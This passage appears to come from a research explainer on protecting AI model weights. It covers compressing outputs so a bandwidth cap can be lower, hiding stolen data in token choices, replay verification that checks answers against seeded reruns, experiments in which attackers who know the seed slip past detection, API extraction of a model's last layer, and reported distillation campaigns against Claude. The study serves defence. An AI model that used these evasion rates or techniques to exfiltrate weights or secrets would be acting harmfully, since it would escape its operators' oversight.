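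Text takes more bits to encode when the weak model predicts it badly. If two continuations are equally likely but the weak model gives them 90% and 10%, encoding the choice takes an average of 1.74 bits instead of 1. The weak model therefore has to suit the text it is compressing.

Greenblatt's post includes an early test by Fabien Roger, who trained a small model to imitate a larger one that always chose its most likely token. The larger model's answers could then be compressed to less than 1 bit per token. Greenblatt had hoped for 0.1 bits, which would require the small model to give the larger model's token a probability of about 93% on average. The test suggested that reaching 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures.

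### Adapters for particular subjects

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested compression on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. They sorted the conversations into 50 subjects, chose ten, and trained an adapter for each, which is a small add-on that tunes a model to one kind of text. The weak model was Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights.

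The compression ratio here is the compressed size divided by the size the text would have without any predictions, about 15 bits per token. Mistral-7B alone reached a ratio of 0.18, and the right adapter lowered this to 0.09, or about 1.35 bits per token. The outer centre rebuilds exactly the same text for the user.

Both sides have to choose the same adapter, and they can do so without sending anything extra by using the user's question, which both have. A simple program that did this picked the right subject only 55% of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10, because even an adapter for the wrong subject helps. The ratio for code fell the most, from 0.28 to 0.10.

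On WildChat, another collection of chatbot conversations, adapters lowered the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10. On Wikipedia articles the improvement was much smaller, from 0.176 to 0.148. The adapters probably learn a lot of the stock phrasing that chatbots use, which would help an operator whose traffic consists of chatbot answers.

These results are still far above 0.1 bits per token. At 1.35 bits, the 8 billion books in Greenblatt's GPT-6 example would take up 135 terabytes, more than the 100 terabytes of weights.

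### Rewriting answers more briefly

Users usually don't need an exact wording, so the operator can also shorten the answer before compressing it. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 257 short Python programming tasks from MBPP. Opus 4.5, a large Anthropic model from late 2025, wrote full solutions and then rewrote them as briefly as it could while keeping enough information to infer the answer. They used Mistral-7B for the compression.

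On AIME, the full solutions had a ratio of 0.073 and the short ones 0.039. Generating ten short versions and keeping the most compressible lowered the ratio from 0.039 to 0.034, which seems a small gain for so much extra text. Keeping the most compressible of ten full solutions lowered the ratio only from 0.073 to 0.063.

The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but their compressed size was more than a quarter of the originals'. Phrases like "Step 1" and "Therefore" take almost no bits to send because the weak model predicts them easily, so the text left after removing them needs more bits per character.

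It is less clear how much the user loses. Choosing the most compressible version barely changed the share of correct answers, but a student may need the explanation that the rewrite leaves out. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of models under pressure to be brief, found that at settings that saved money, 51.9% of the answers from six models were correct but no longer matched what the model would normally have written. A weak model outside the secure environment could expand the short answer, but the added explanation would be its own and might be wrong.

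### Ten yes-or-no questions

The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Haiku 4.5, a small model from the same family as Opus, runs outside the boundary. It drafts an answer, writes ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, and revises the draft after Opus answers them from inside. Only the ten answers cross the boundary outward, at one bit each. The questions don't count toward the cap, which applies only to outgoing data.

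In one geometry problem, Haiku confused the fold in a sheet of paper with one of the line segments in the question. When asked whether the two were the same, Opus answered no, and Haiku then found the right length.

Rinberg and colleagues tried this on problems that Haiku had first got wrong and a larger model had got right. In a control, Haiku answered its own questions, so no information came from Opus. The table gives the share of problems Haiku then got right, averaged over three runs.

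| Test | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH: algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH: geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH: number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
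| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

According to the paper's summary, ten bits recover 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on the easier tests and 7 to 38% on the harder ones (the last three rows). These figures are correct, but they include gains Haiku could have made alone. Across all 557 problems, Haiku solved about 118 with answers from Opus and about 107 with its own. On AIME, it did better without Opus. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and the difference there is less than one problem per run.

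The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether Opus could see the correct answers in these tests. In a variant where Opus definitely had to rely on its own solution, the average across the eight tests was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% without it. That variant also let a judge stop the questions early, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

The transcripts suggest why Opus made so little difference. In 31% of the successful cases, Opus answered yes to every question, and Haiku corrected its own mistake anyway. In a published example about a shopping bill, Haiku asks whether the total of $16 is correct. Opus wrongly says no, but Haiku still reaches the right answer.

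Some of the successes may also be luck on a second attempt. Without any questions, Haiku got 59% wrong when it retried 39 AIME problems that it had previously solved.

Opus helped more when it also wrote the questions. Haiku then solved about 141 of the 557 problems, including 13.1% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. But Haiku can't interpret the answers without seeing the questions, so the questions would also have to leave the secure environment, bringing the total to far more than ten bits. Asking 100 questions instead of ten gave small and inconsistent gains.

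Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Opus could use the ten bits much more simply by sending the answer itself. Haiku would not get the working, but it would get the right answer whenever Opus had it. The question method makes more sense when the answer is too long to send, as with a program. However, Haiku's questions about its programs often missed the actual bug and dealt with unhelpful points, such as whether to add optional labels.

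The method can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. In a test on problems that all the models had initially answered correctly, Haiku got 11.3% of the geometry problems wrong after the exchange, but under 1% of the school mathematics problems.

### What this does to the cap

Suppose a service sends out 1 terabyte of text a day and its model also takes up 1 terabyte. The table applies each ratio to that traffic and assumes that the thief uses the entire cap and doesn't compress the weights.

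| Method | Daily cap | Days to steal the model |
|---|---|---|
| No further compression | 1 terabyte | 1 |
| Weak model alone | 180 gigabytes | 5.6 |
| Weak model with adapters | 90 gigabytes | 11 |
| Brief rewrite | 34 gigabytes | 29 |
| Ten questions, if they always worked | 0.6 to 4 gigabytes | 250 to 1,700 |

The brief rewrite looks better than it should because the test used mathematics solutions, which already compressed to 0.073 without rewriting. Its advantage over adapters might be smaller for ordinary chat.

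The last row is unrealistic because the cap has to leave room for answers that the questions fail to produce. The inner centre could run its own copy of Haiku to check the result, and send a full answer if the result is bad. If ten bits were enough for 30% of answers and the rest needed adapters, the cap would be about 63 gigabytes a day and the theft would take 16 days. An operator would lower the cap more by improving the ordinary compression than by shrinking the successful cases further.

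Greenblatt originally proposed a limit on lifetime output. For a model that serves this much traffic for six months, such a limit would require compression by a factor of 18 to 180. Adapters compress outputs by a factor of about 11. Rewriting compresses them by a factor of about 29, which might be enough for the largest models if customers accepted brief answers.

A thief can compress the weights too. Lossless compression shrinks them by only about a third, because half of each 16-bit weight is nearly random (Nikulin, 2026, *Unweight*, a Cloudflare technical report). But if the thief accepts a worse copy and compresses the weights 16-fold, the 29 days in the table fall to less than two.

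### Computing, delay and exact wording

Compressing text with a language model takes a lot of computation. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 181 kilobytes per second on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, using a model with only half a billion weights. At that speed, compressing 1 terabyte of text a day takes about 64 chips. The outer centre has to run the same model to decompress the text, which is probably slower because it has to decode each token before it can predict the next.

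*Information Capacity* (2025) notes that larger models compress text better but need more computing. If the computing needed grows in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-weight model would need around 900 A100s for compression alone. Newer chips would reduce that number, but the operator would still have to pay for a second set of machines.

The two copies of the weak model must also calculate exactly the same probabilities. Small rounding differences between machines can make the outer centre decode a wrong token, and every later prediction is then based on the wrong text. Rinberg and colleagues propose restarting the code about every 64 tokens to contain such errors, but a restart doesn't correct the wrong token, so the later text may still be garbled. They say the method needs more work. A checksum would at least let the outer centre detect the error and request the answer again.

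Sending one token at a time would be wasteful because each message needs some addressing data. Greenblatt suggests putting about ten tokens from each of 128 answers in each message. Users would then see the text appear in short bursts, a minor inconvenience. Rewriting causes more delay because the strong model has to finish the first version before it can shorten it. The question method needs a draft, a round of questions and a revision before the user sees the final answer.

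Lossless compression is safe for code, but a rewrite might change what a program does. The same is true of the commands an AI agent issues to carry out a task, because one wrong character in a file name can make a command fail. An operator could instead run the agent inside the boundary and send out only the finished work, though someone would still have to check that work. Images have no equivalent of rewording, and Rinberg and colleagues tested only text, so their compression ratios may not hold for images.

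These experiments also do not show whether the question method works for advice, creative writing or other tasks without a single correct answer. Doctors or engineers who received a reconstructed answer might not realise that the strong model did not write it.

### What the remaining bits can carry

Compression reduces how much data leaves, but the remaining bits can still carry stolen data. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in 26 sets of ten yes-or-no answers. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that someone with access to the model could use their methods to get more secret information out per bit.

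Compression may even make a theft of weights harder to detect. An arithmetic decoder turns random-looking bits into text that the weak model could plausibly have written, and encrypted data looks random. If an intruder replaced a compressed answer with encrypted pieces of the weights, the outer centre could decode them into a fluent reply to the user's question. Users might eventually complain, because the reply would be only as good as the weak model's own, but a filter that looks for gibberish would not catch it. To detect the theft, the operator has to check whether the strong model would have given that answer.

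## Replaying responses to detect hidden data

An intruder who controls an inference server can hide stolen data in answers that read normally and fit under the bandwidth cap. A language model can usually continue a sentence in several reasonable ways, and the intruder can let the stolen data influence which one the user sees. Replay verification is meant to catch this by recomputing some of the answers on a trusted machine.

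### How much data ordinary text can hide

Suppose a model has written "The meeting has moved to" and gives the next word these probabilities: Tuesday 50%, Wednesday 25%, Thursday 12.5% and Friday 12.5%. The entropy of this choice is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits

If hidden data determines the day, but each day still comes up as often as the model's probabilities specify, the choice can carry up to 1.75 bits on average. A reader can't tell that the day encodes data, because any of the four days would have been fine.

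Other tokens, such as the "time" that follows "Once upon a", can carry almost nothing. If tokens carry 1 bit each on average, a 500-token answer can hide 500 bits, or almost two encryption keys. A service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day produces 250 billion tokens at four bytes each, which could hide about 31 gigabytes. At that rate, a thief could take a 1-terabyte model in about a month without making any answer look odd.

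A thief who didn't care whether the output looked normal could send data faster. Choosing freely from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would carry about 17.6 bits per token, but the text would be incoherent.

### What keyword and perplexity filters miss

The simplest filter searches answers for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of digits. It would stop an intruder who pasted the weights into an answer as numbers, but not one who encoded them in normal words.

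A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a reference model. If that model gives the n tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Incoherent text has a very high perplexity, so the filter catches it easily. But "The meeting has moved to Thursday" gets the same score whether the model sampled the day randomly or a thief chose it to encode data.

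A cleverer filter of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, if ordinary cryptography works at all, a sender can hide a message nearly as long as the available entropy allows, and no efficient test can reliably distinguish the response carrying it from an honest one. The defender therefore has to reduce the entropy.

### The seed settles the choice

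The sampling seed makes a model's random choices reproducible. A fixed formula turns the seed into a series of random-looking numbers, which determine the tokens the model picks. In one common method, each token gets a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability. For example, Tuesday might get 0 to 0.5, Wednesday 0.5 to 0.75, Thursday 0.75 to 0.875, and Friday the rest. If the seed produces 0.62, the model picks Wednesday. A trusted machine with the same model, prompt and seed also gets Wednesday, so a server that returns Thursday did not follow the same procedure. Knowing the seed ideally reduces the entropy of this choice from 1.75 bits to zero.

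This is Lampson's "masking" applied to text instead of bills.

vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, uses another method called Gumbel-Max. The model gives each token i a raw score ℓᵢ, known as a logit. The sampler divides this by the temperature T, a setting that controls how varied the text is, and adds a random bonus gᵢ that depends on the seed. The expected token is

Y* = the token i with the largest ℓᵢ/T + gᵢ

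The bonuses follow a distribution that makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, credit the formal version of this defence to Roy Rinberg and colleagues, who published it in November 2025. Rinberg also led the later experiments with compressed answers and yes-or-no questions. The scheme works like this:

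1. The machine that passes answers to users logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the exact version of the model and its software.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged answers at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and answer, and works out the expected token at every position.
4. It scores the mismatches, and the security team investigates if the scores are bad enough.

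In the third step, the verifier predicts the next token at each position, given the server's answer up to that point. If it wrote its own answer from scratch, the two texts could diverge. For example, if the server wrote "the cat sat beside" and the replay produced "the cat sat on", the texts would continue differently and later comparisons would be meaningless. The verifier can predict the tokens at all positions in a single pass, which uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as writing an answer does, at least for short texts.

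Checking a small random sample of answers is enough to detect a large theft. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 12,500 has the same chance of including at least 100. These sample sizes barely depend on how many answers the service sends. A service that sends a terabyte a day in two-kilobyte answers sends 500 million of them, so 12,500 is one in 40,000. The scheme's designers estimate that one verification chip for about every 200,000 inference chips would suffice. But sampling would almost certainly miss a key that fits in one answer, as would spot checks by people.

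### Why honest replays don't match exactly

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of such sums. Different chips add the numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch.

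Mixture-of-experts models can magnify these differences. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If two experts are almost equally suitable for a token, a tiny rounding difference can change which one handles it, and that may noticeably change the logits.

This usually doesn't matter. If the seed produces 0.62 and the boundaries move by a thousandth, the word is still Wednesday. But if the seed produces 0.7499, the same shift could turn Wednesday into Thursday.

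In one experiment, the scheme's designers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to answer the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, then arranged the answers as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation and about 5% had two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, 99.8% of the points had only one continuation, which suggests that much of the variation in GPT-4o mini's answers comes from how a busy commercial service runs.

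Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models and found that 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens in honest answers didn't match the replay. Because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, an operator can't treat every mismatch as a theft.

The operator could try to remove the variation instead. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has shown that a server can produce identical results every time, though this then required about 60% more computing. Getting identical results is also much harder when the server and the verifier use different kinds of chip. Replay would still be necessary, because an intruder could ignore the seed, but it would be much more sensitive, since any mismatch would be suspicious.

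### Scoring a mismatch with Token-DiFR

A useful score has to separate near-ties from choices that rounding can't explain. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed one such score, Token-DiFR, in *DiFR*. The verifier regenerates the random bonuses from the seed, then measures how far the served token fell short of the token that should have won. A small gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests that the server ran different software or chose the token for another reason.

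*DiFR* mainly addresses a more everyday problem. Many companies sell access to the same open models, and customers can't easily tell whether a company runs the model correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR detected all the faulty set-ups tested within a few thousand tokens. It also caught the major faults when the provider and the verifier used different chips. It works with vLLM as it stands, if both sides use the same seed. An AI company could therefore use replay to find its own bugs, which may be easier to justify paying for than protection against a theft that might never happen.

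Thieves are harder to catch than bugs because a thief can deviate rarely and only where the deviation looks innocent, while a server with the wrong settings deviates all the time.

The theft-detection scheme uses the same kind of score to estimate how likely an honest server is to return a given token, allowing for rounding. It then sorts tokens into three classes and counts how much data each could carry:

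| Class | Could rounding explain the token? | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Plausibly | Nothing, unless other tokens would also pass |
| Suspicious | Probably not, but the token is among the model's top eight or so | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Probably not, and the token is further down the list | About 17 bits |

The 3 bits come from log₂ 8, since a thief who stays within the top eight has at most eight options.

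### The security game

Security researchers often state what a defence must achieve as a game. Here the attacker has an accomplice outside the data centre and controls the server inside. The defender is a "warden". The secret is a random string of n bits, which stands in for the weights, and the game lasts for M prompts:

1. The accomplice sends a prompt and a seed.
2. The server returns either the honest answer or one of its own choosing.
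3. The warden may inspect the answer and may raise an alarm, but has a limited number of inspections and alarms.

The warden wins if it raises an alarm on a dishonest answer, or if the accomplice can't state the whole secret at the end. The attacker wins if the accomplice states it correctly, or if the warden exceeds either limit. The limit on alarms prevents the warden from raising an alarm on every answer.

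A warden who inspects B of the M answers cannot reduce the attacker's chance of escape below (M − B)/M, because the attacker can put the entire secret into one answer. A warden who inspects 1% of the answers misses this attack 99% of the time. This weakness hardly matters for weights, since a terabyte cannot fit into one chat answer, but it matters a great deal for keys, which are short enough to fit.

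### What Theorem 5.1 shows

The scheme's main result, Theorem 5.1, limits what an inspected answer can carry. Take an answer of ℓ tokens, and suppose that the warden accepts it only if an honest server with the same seed would produce it with a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). Here τ is a strictness setting in bits per token. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers can pass. Choosing one of N possible answers carries at most log₂ N bits, so

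hidden data per accepted answer ≤ ℓτ bits

If τ is 0.1, a 500-token answer can carry at most 50 bits, compared with 500 in the earlier example. The chance of getting an n-bit secret through in an answer of ℓ tokens is at most about 2^(ℓτ − n), which is negligible once n is much larger than ℓτ.

This result is strong because it doesn't depend on how the attacker hides the data. It also assumes the accomplice has more help than a real one might, including the seed and the model's exact probabilities. An accomplice could plausibly approximate those probabilities if they had already stolen a smaller model that the service also offers.

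A lower τ gives the warden more false alarms, because honest answers that happen to contain several unlikely rounding errors will also fail. The designers expect that a careful attacker who knew the seed could get close to the theorem's upper bound.

The designers also derived tighter limits for an attacker who doesn't know the random numbers in advance. If one token in 50 has two acceptable values and the rest have one, and the server has little time to search for answers that suit the attacker, the limit is only slightly above 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits in a 500-token answer. But an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties than usual, and the designers leave open how much this would help.

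### From one day to 200

The designers measured the limits on four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They had each model answer 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations also used in the compression tests, in up to 500 tokens per answer. They then replayed the answers and counted how many alternative tokens the warden would have accepted, but didn't run an actual theft.

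For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the theoretical capacity. The false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the warden wrongly classed as dangerous, was below 0.01%. This excludes honest tokens classed as suspicious, which made up as much as another 0.5%. If false alarms occur independently, a per-token rate of 0.01% affects about 5% of 500-token answers.

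With longer prompts, from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, the results for three of the models became slightly worse.

A service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day would then leak at most about 5 gigabytes a day. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one, which moves the theft from the fastest of the three speeds to the slowest. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of replay, because a one-day theft would require filling the entire output with stolen data, which a perplexity filter would detect. Replay limits the leak to half a percent of the theoretical capacity, or about 0.09 bits per token, which is about one-eleventh of what a thief could leak by hiding 1 bit per token in normal text.

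The thief can also compress the weights first. If the 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues tested on a small model also works on a large one, the theft would take 12.5 days instead of 200. Replay therefore works best as one of several controls. The operator still needs the cap, because replay only limits hidden data to a share of whatever the service sends.

### What the operator has to trust

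The scheme moves trust from the inference server to the machines around it. It relies on these assumptions:

- The logs are complete and accurate. If the server can send an answer that the log doesn't contain, or can log a different answer from the one it sent, replay checks the wrong text.
- The verification server runs the right code. It can be slow, so the operator can keep its software simple and cut it off from most networks.
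- The attacker can't predict or influence which answers the verifier will check. Otherwise the stolen data goes into the others.
- The verification server isn't an exit itself. It holds a copy of the weights too, but it only has to send out verdicts, so the operator can set a very low cap on its line.
- Every answer belongs to a logged prompt, and the attacker can't send information in other ways, such as by varying the delay before each answer.

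The seed needs protection as well. In the game, the accomplice may choose it, but the designers advise real systems to use a trusted random number generator. Whoever picks the seed can partly influence the answer, and a replay with the same seed would match perfectly, so it would not reveal this influence. Services that let customers set their own seeds would have to stop or treat those requests separately.

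Some companies speed up their models by having a smaller model draft several tokens for the main model to accept or reject. The verifier then has to reproduce this procedure. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which gives a thief more room to hide data.

Replaying a random sample also doesn't stop leaks by itself, because the answers have already been sent. An operator could instead hold each answer until the verifier passes it, and have the server write a new one if it fails. The verifier would then have to check every answer, which might take between a fifth and a third of the computing needed to write them, given the three- to fivefold difference in efficiency. Users would also wait a little longer.

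### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker might deviate from the expected output so rarely that no single response looks suspicious. Repeated testing might catch this, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of wrongly flagging an uncompromised server at least once a year.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid this with a method that resembles a gambler betting against the server's honesty. The gambler's money represents the evidence. It starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

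new evidence = old evidence × [1 + λ(A − q)]

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding wouldn't easily explain, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. The stake, λ, depends only on earlier answers and is zero unless these mismatches have been unusually common.

For example, let q be 10% and λ be 5. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If the server is honest and q is exactly right, the average factor is

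0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the gambler gains nothing on average. A theorem from 1939 then gives the evidence at most a 1 in 200 chance of *ever* reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The alarm goes off at 200. Allowing another 1 in 200 for the possibility that q is too low, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%.

The method runs seven such bets, each with a different minimum gap, and averages them, because it isn't obvious how wide a gap should count as hard to explain.

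### Thieves with and without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested replay against two kinds of attacker. The first can't see the seed, which requires a design that keeps the random numbers outside the compromised server. Because this attacker doesn't know which token the verifier expects, it causes mismatches that rounding can't explain. The second attacker knows the seed and deviates only when tokens are nearly tied, where an honest server might deviate too.

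The experiment used 125 honest answers to set the seven gaps, another 125 to estimate q, and 250 more prompts for testing. Each test used 1,000 streams of 250 answers, drawn at random with replacement from the answers to the test prompts. For attackers who have the seed, the table shows the share of streams that set off the alarm at three rates of hidden data, measured in bits per token.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Without the seed: median answers until the alarm | With the seed: bits per token and share caught |
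|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.007: 0%; 0.018: 46%; 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.010: 6%; 0.026: 100%; 0.047: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.007: 0%; 0.017: 0%; 0.030: 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.010: 0%; 0.024: 0%; 0.046: 2% |

The alarm flagged every stream from the attackers without the seed, who hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. It flagged no honest streams.

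Attackers with the seed did much better, especially on the last two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their answers contain more mismatches even without hidden data, including some that are hard to explain as near-ties. These mismatches make hidden data harder to detect. Four models aren't enough to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause, because the models also differ in other ways.

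The same experiment tested the three-class rule from November 2025 as an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. The alarm missed every stream from the attackers without the seed but flagged at least 98% of the honest streams. The attackers chose only tokens that the model rated highly, so the rule classed their deviations as suspicious, never as dangerous. Honest servers sometimes return a low-rated token because of rounding, which the rule classes as dangerous.

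The false alarms are consistent with the earlier figure of 0.01%. A stream contains roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, so at that rate an honest stream should have five to eleven dangerous ones. The result doesn't refute Theorem 5.1. The designers of the rule never proposed raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, and left each operator to decide how to combine the scores. An operator who also counted the suspicious tokens might have noticed the theft.

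The test may overstate how well the new method would work in practice. The 1,000 streams for each test all come from the same 250 answers, so they are far from 1,000 independent trials. The server also handled one request at a time, and a busy service that batches requests would probably produce more honest mismatches where a thief could hide data.

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only while prompts, software and hardware stay as they were when the operator estimated q. If customers' prompts change, the operator may have to estimate q again. If the theft had already begun when the operator estimated q, the operator will have counted it as normal behavior.

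Another feature favours the attackers, who relied on the service giving customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Some commercial services don't provide these. Withholding them would make hidden data harder to read, though an attacker could probably still get data out more slowly without them.

### What still gets through

The attacker who hid 0.03 bits per token in the answers of Qwen3-30B-A3B went undetected in every stream. At four bytes per token, a terabyte of text a day is 250 billion tokens, so this rate would give

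250 billion × 0.03 = 7.5 billion bits, or about 0.9 gigabytes, per day

A 1-terabyte model would take about three years to steal, by which time it would probably be obsolete. With 16-fold compression it would take a little over two months. A 100-megabyte secret, such as the source code of a training system, would take under three hours, and a 256-bit key would fit in about 17 answers of 500 tokens.

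The experiment doesn't show that a theft on this scale would stay hidden. The 250 answers in a stream contained about 70,000 tokens, which carried about 2,100 hidden bits. That is enough for eight encryption keys, but a terabyte is nearly four billion times as much. During such a theft, a verifier that checks one answer in 40,000 would check 12,500 answers on the first day.

More answers help only if the thief causes mismatches more often than q allows. With just 125 honest answers, q has to allow for a certain kind of mismatch in up to 5.6% of honest answers, even if none of the 125 contains it. With 12,500 honest answers, this would fall to about 0.06%. A large service could easily collect that many, and might then catch thieves who went undetected in the test. A thief who matches the honest pattern closely enough would still go undetected, but would have to send less data.

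The operator can also make the seed harder to get. A trusted machine could hold it and release the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token. This requires more communication between machines, but little computation compared with running the model. It would leave the attacker in a position closer to that of the attackers who were caught after 6 to 14 answers.

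Replay still lets through any hidden message that the model itself wrote, as well as genuine answers that a customer might use to train a copy of the model.

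## Copying a model through its permitted outputs

Suppose a service multiplies each number it receives by one secret number, then adds another. A customer sends 3 and gets 17, then sends 5 and gets 27. The inputs differ by 2 and the outputs by 10, so the first secret number is 10 / 2 = 5, and the second is 17 - (3 × 5) = 2. The customer has learned everything the operator wanted to hide from two correct answers that the operator meant to release.

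A language model has far more secret numbers, called weights, and combines them in far more complicated ways, so nobody can solve for all of them like this. But its answers still depend on its weights, and a customer who collects enough answers can sometimes work out a few of them, or train another model to behave similarly. Replay verification can't prevent this, because the customer wants the same answers that an honest server gives. A bandwidth cap doesn't help much, since a useful collection of answers is much smaller than the model.

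### Recovering one layer of the weights

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered actual weights from commercial models by sending requests as a customer would. They targeted the last layer, which turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the scores far outnumber the internal numbers and are closely related to each other. An attacker with enough scores can work out how many internal numbers there are (the model's hidden dimension) and then the layer itself.

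"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and confirmed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo, a larger OpenAI model, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, for under $200. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

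The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA-65B, an open model on which the method was also tested, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. The method recovered each layer only up to a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the model's answers. Earlier methods could recover whole networks almost exactly, but only much smaller and simpler ones.

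The attack relied on services that, in addition to text, gave customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. After Carlini and colleagues told the companies about the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive.

### Distillation campaigns against Claude

Distillation trains a weaker model (the student) to imitate a stronger one (the teacher), and it needs only the text of the teacher's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do it through the public service, usually in breach of the terms of use. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write practice tasks for it, in which case the student may never copy the teacher's wording.

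In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

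A second account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gives these counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
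| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two are SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which according to Anthropic set up a reseller through a shell company to collect them. Anthropic had already written to US senators about Alibaba, and in that letter it counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. That period overlaps with the one covered by the later count, so the figures can't be added together. The daily average in the later count is about two and a half times as high, so either the campaign sped up or Anthropic later identified more of it.

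Even campaigns this large would fit easily under a bandwidth cap. At two kilobytes per answer, the 16 million exchanges from February come to 32 gigabytes, which a service that sends out a terabyte a day sends in 46 minutes. Coding sessions are often longer than chat answers, so the real total could be ten times higher. That would still be only a third of one day's output, and the exchanges were spread over much longer than a day.

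A smaller collection may also be enough. An earlier project, O1 Journey, fine-tuned a base model on tens of thousands of reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer), and the resulting model outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025). A set of 50,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each would take up about 2 gigabytes.

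### How Anthropic and OpenAI identified the companies

Anthropic says it linked each February campaign to a company "with high confidence", using IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the campaign's timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

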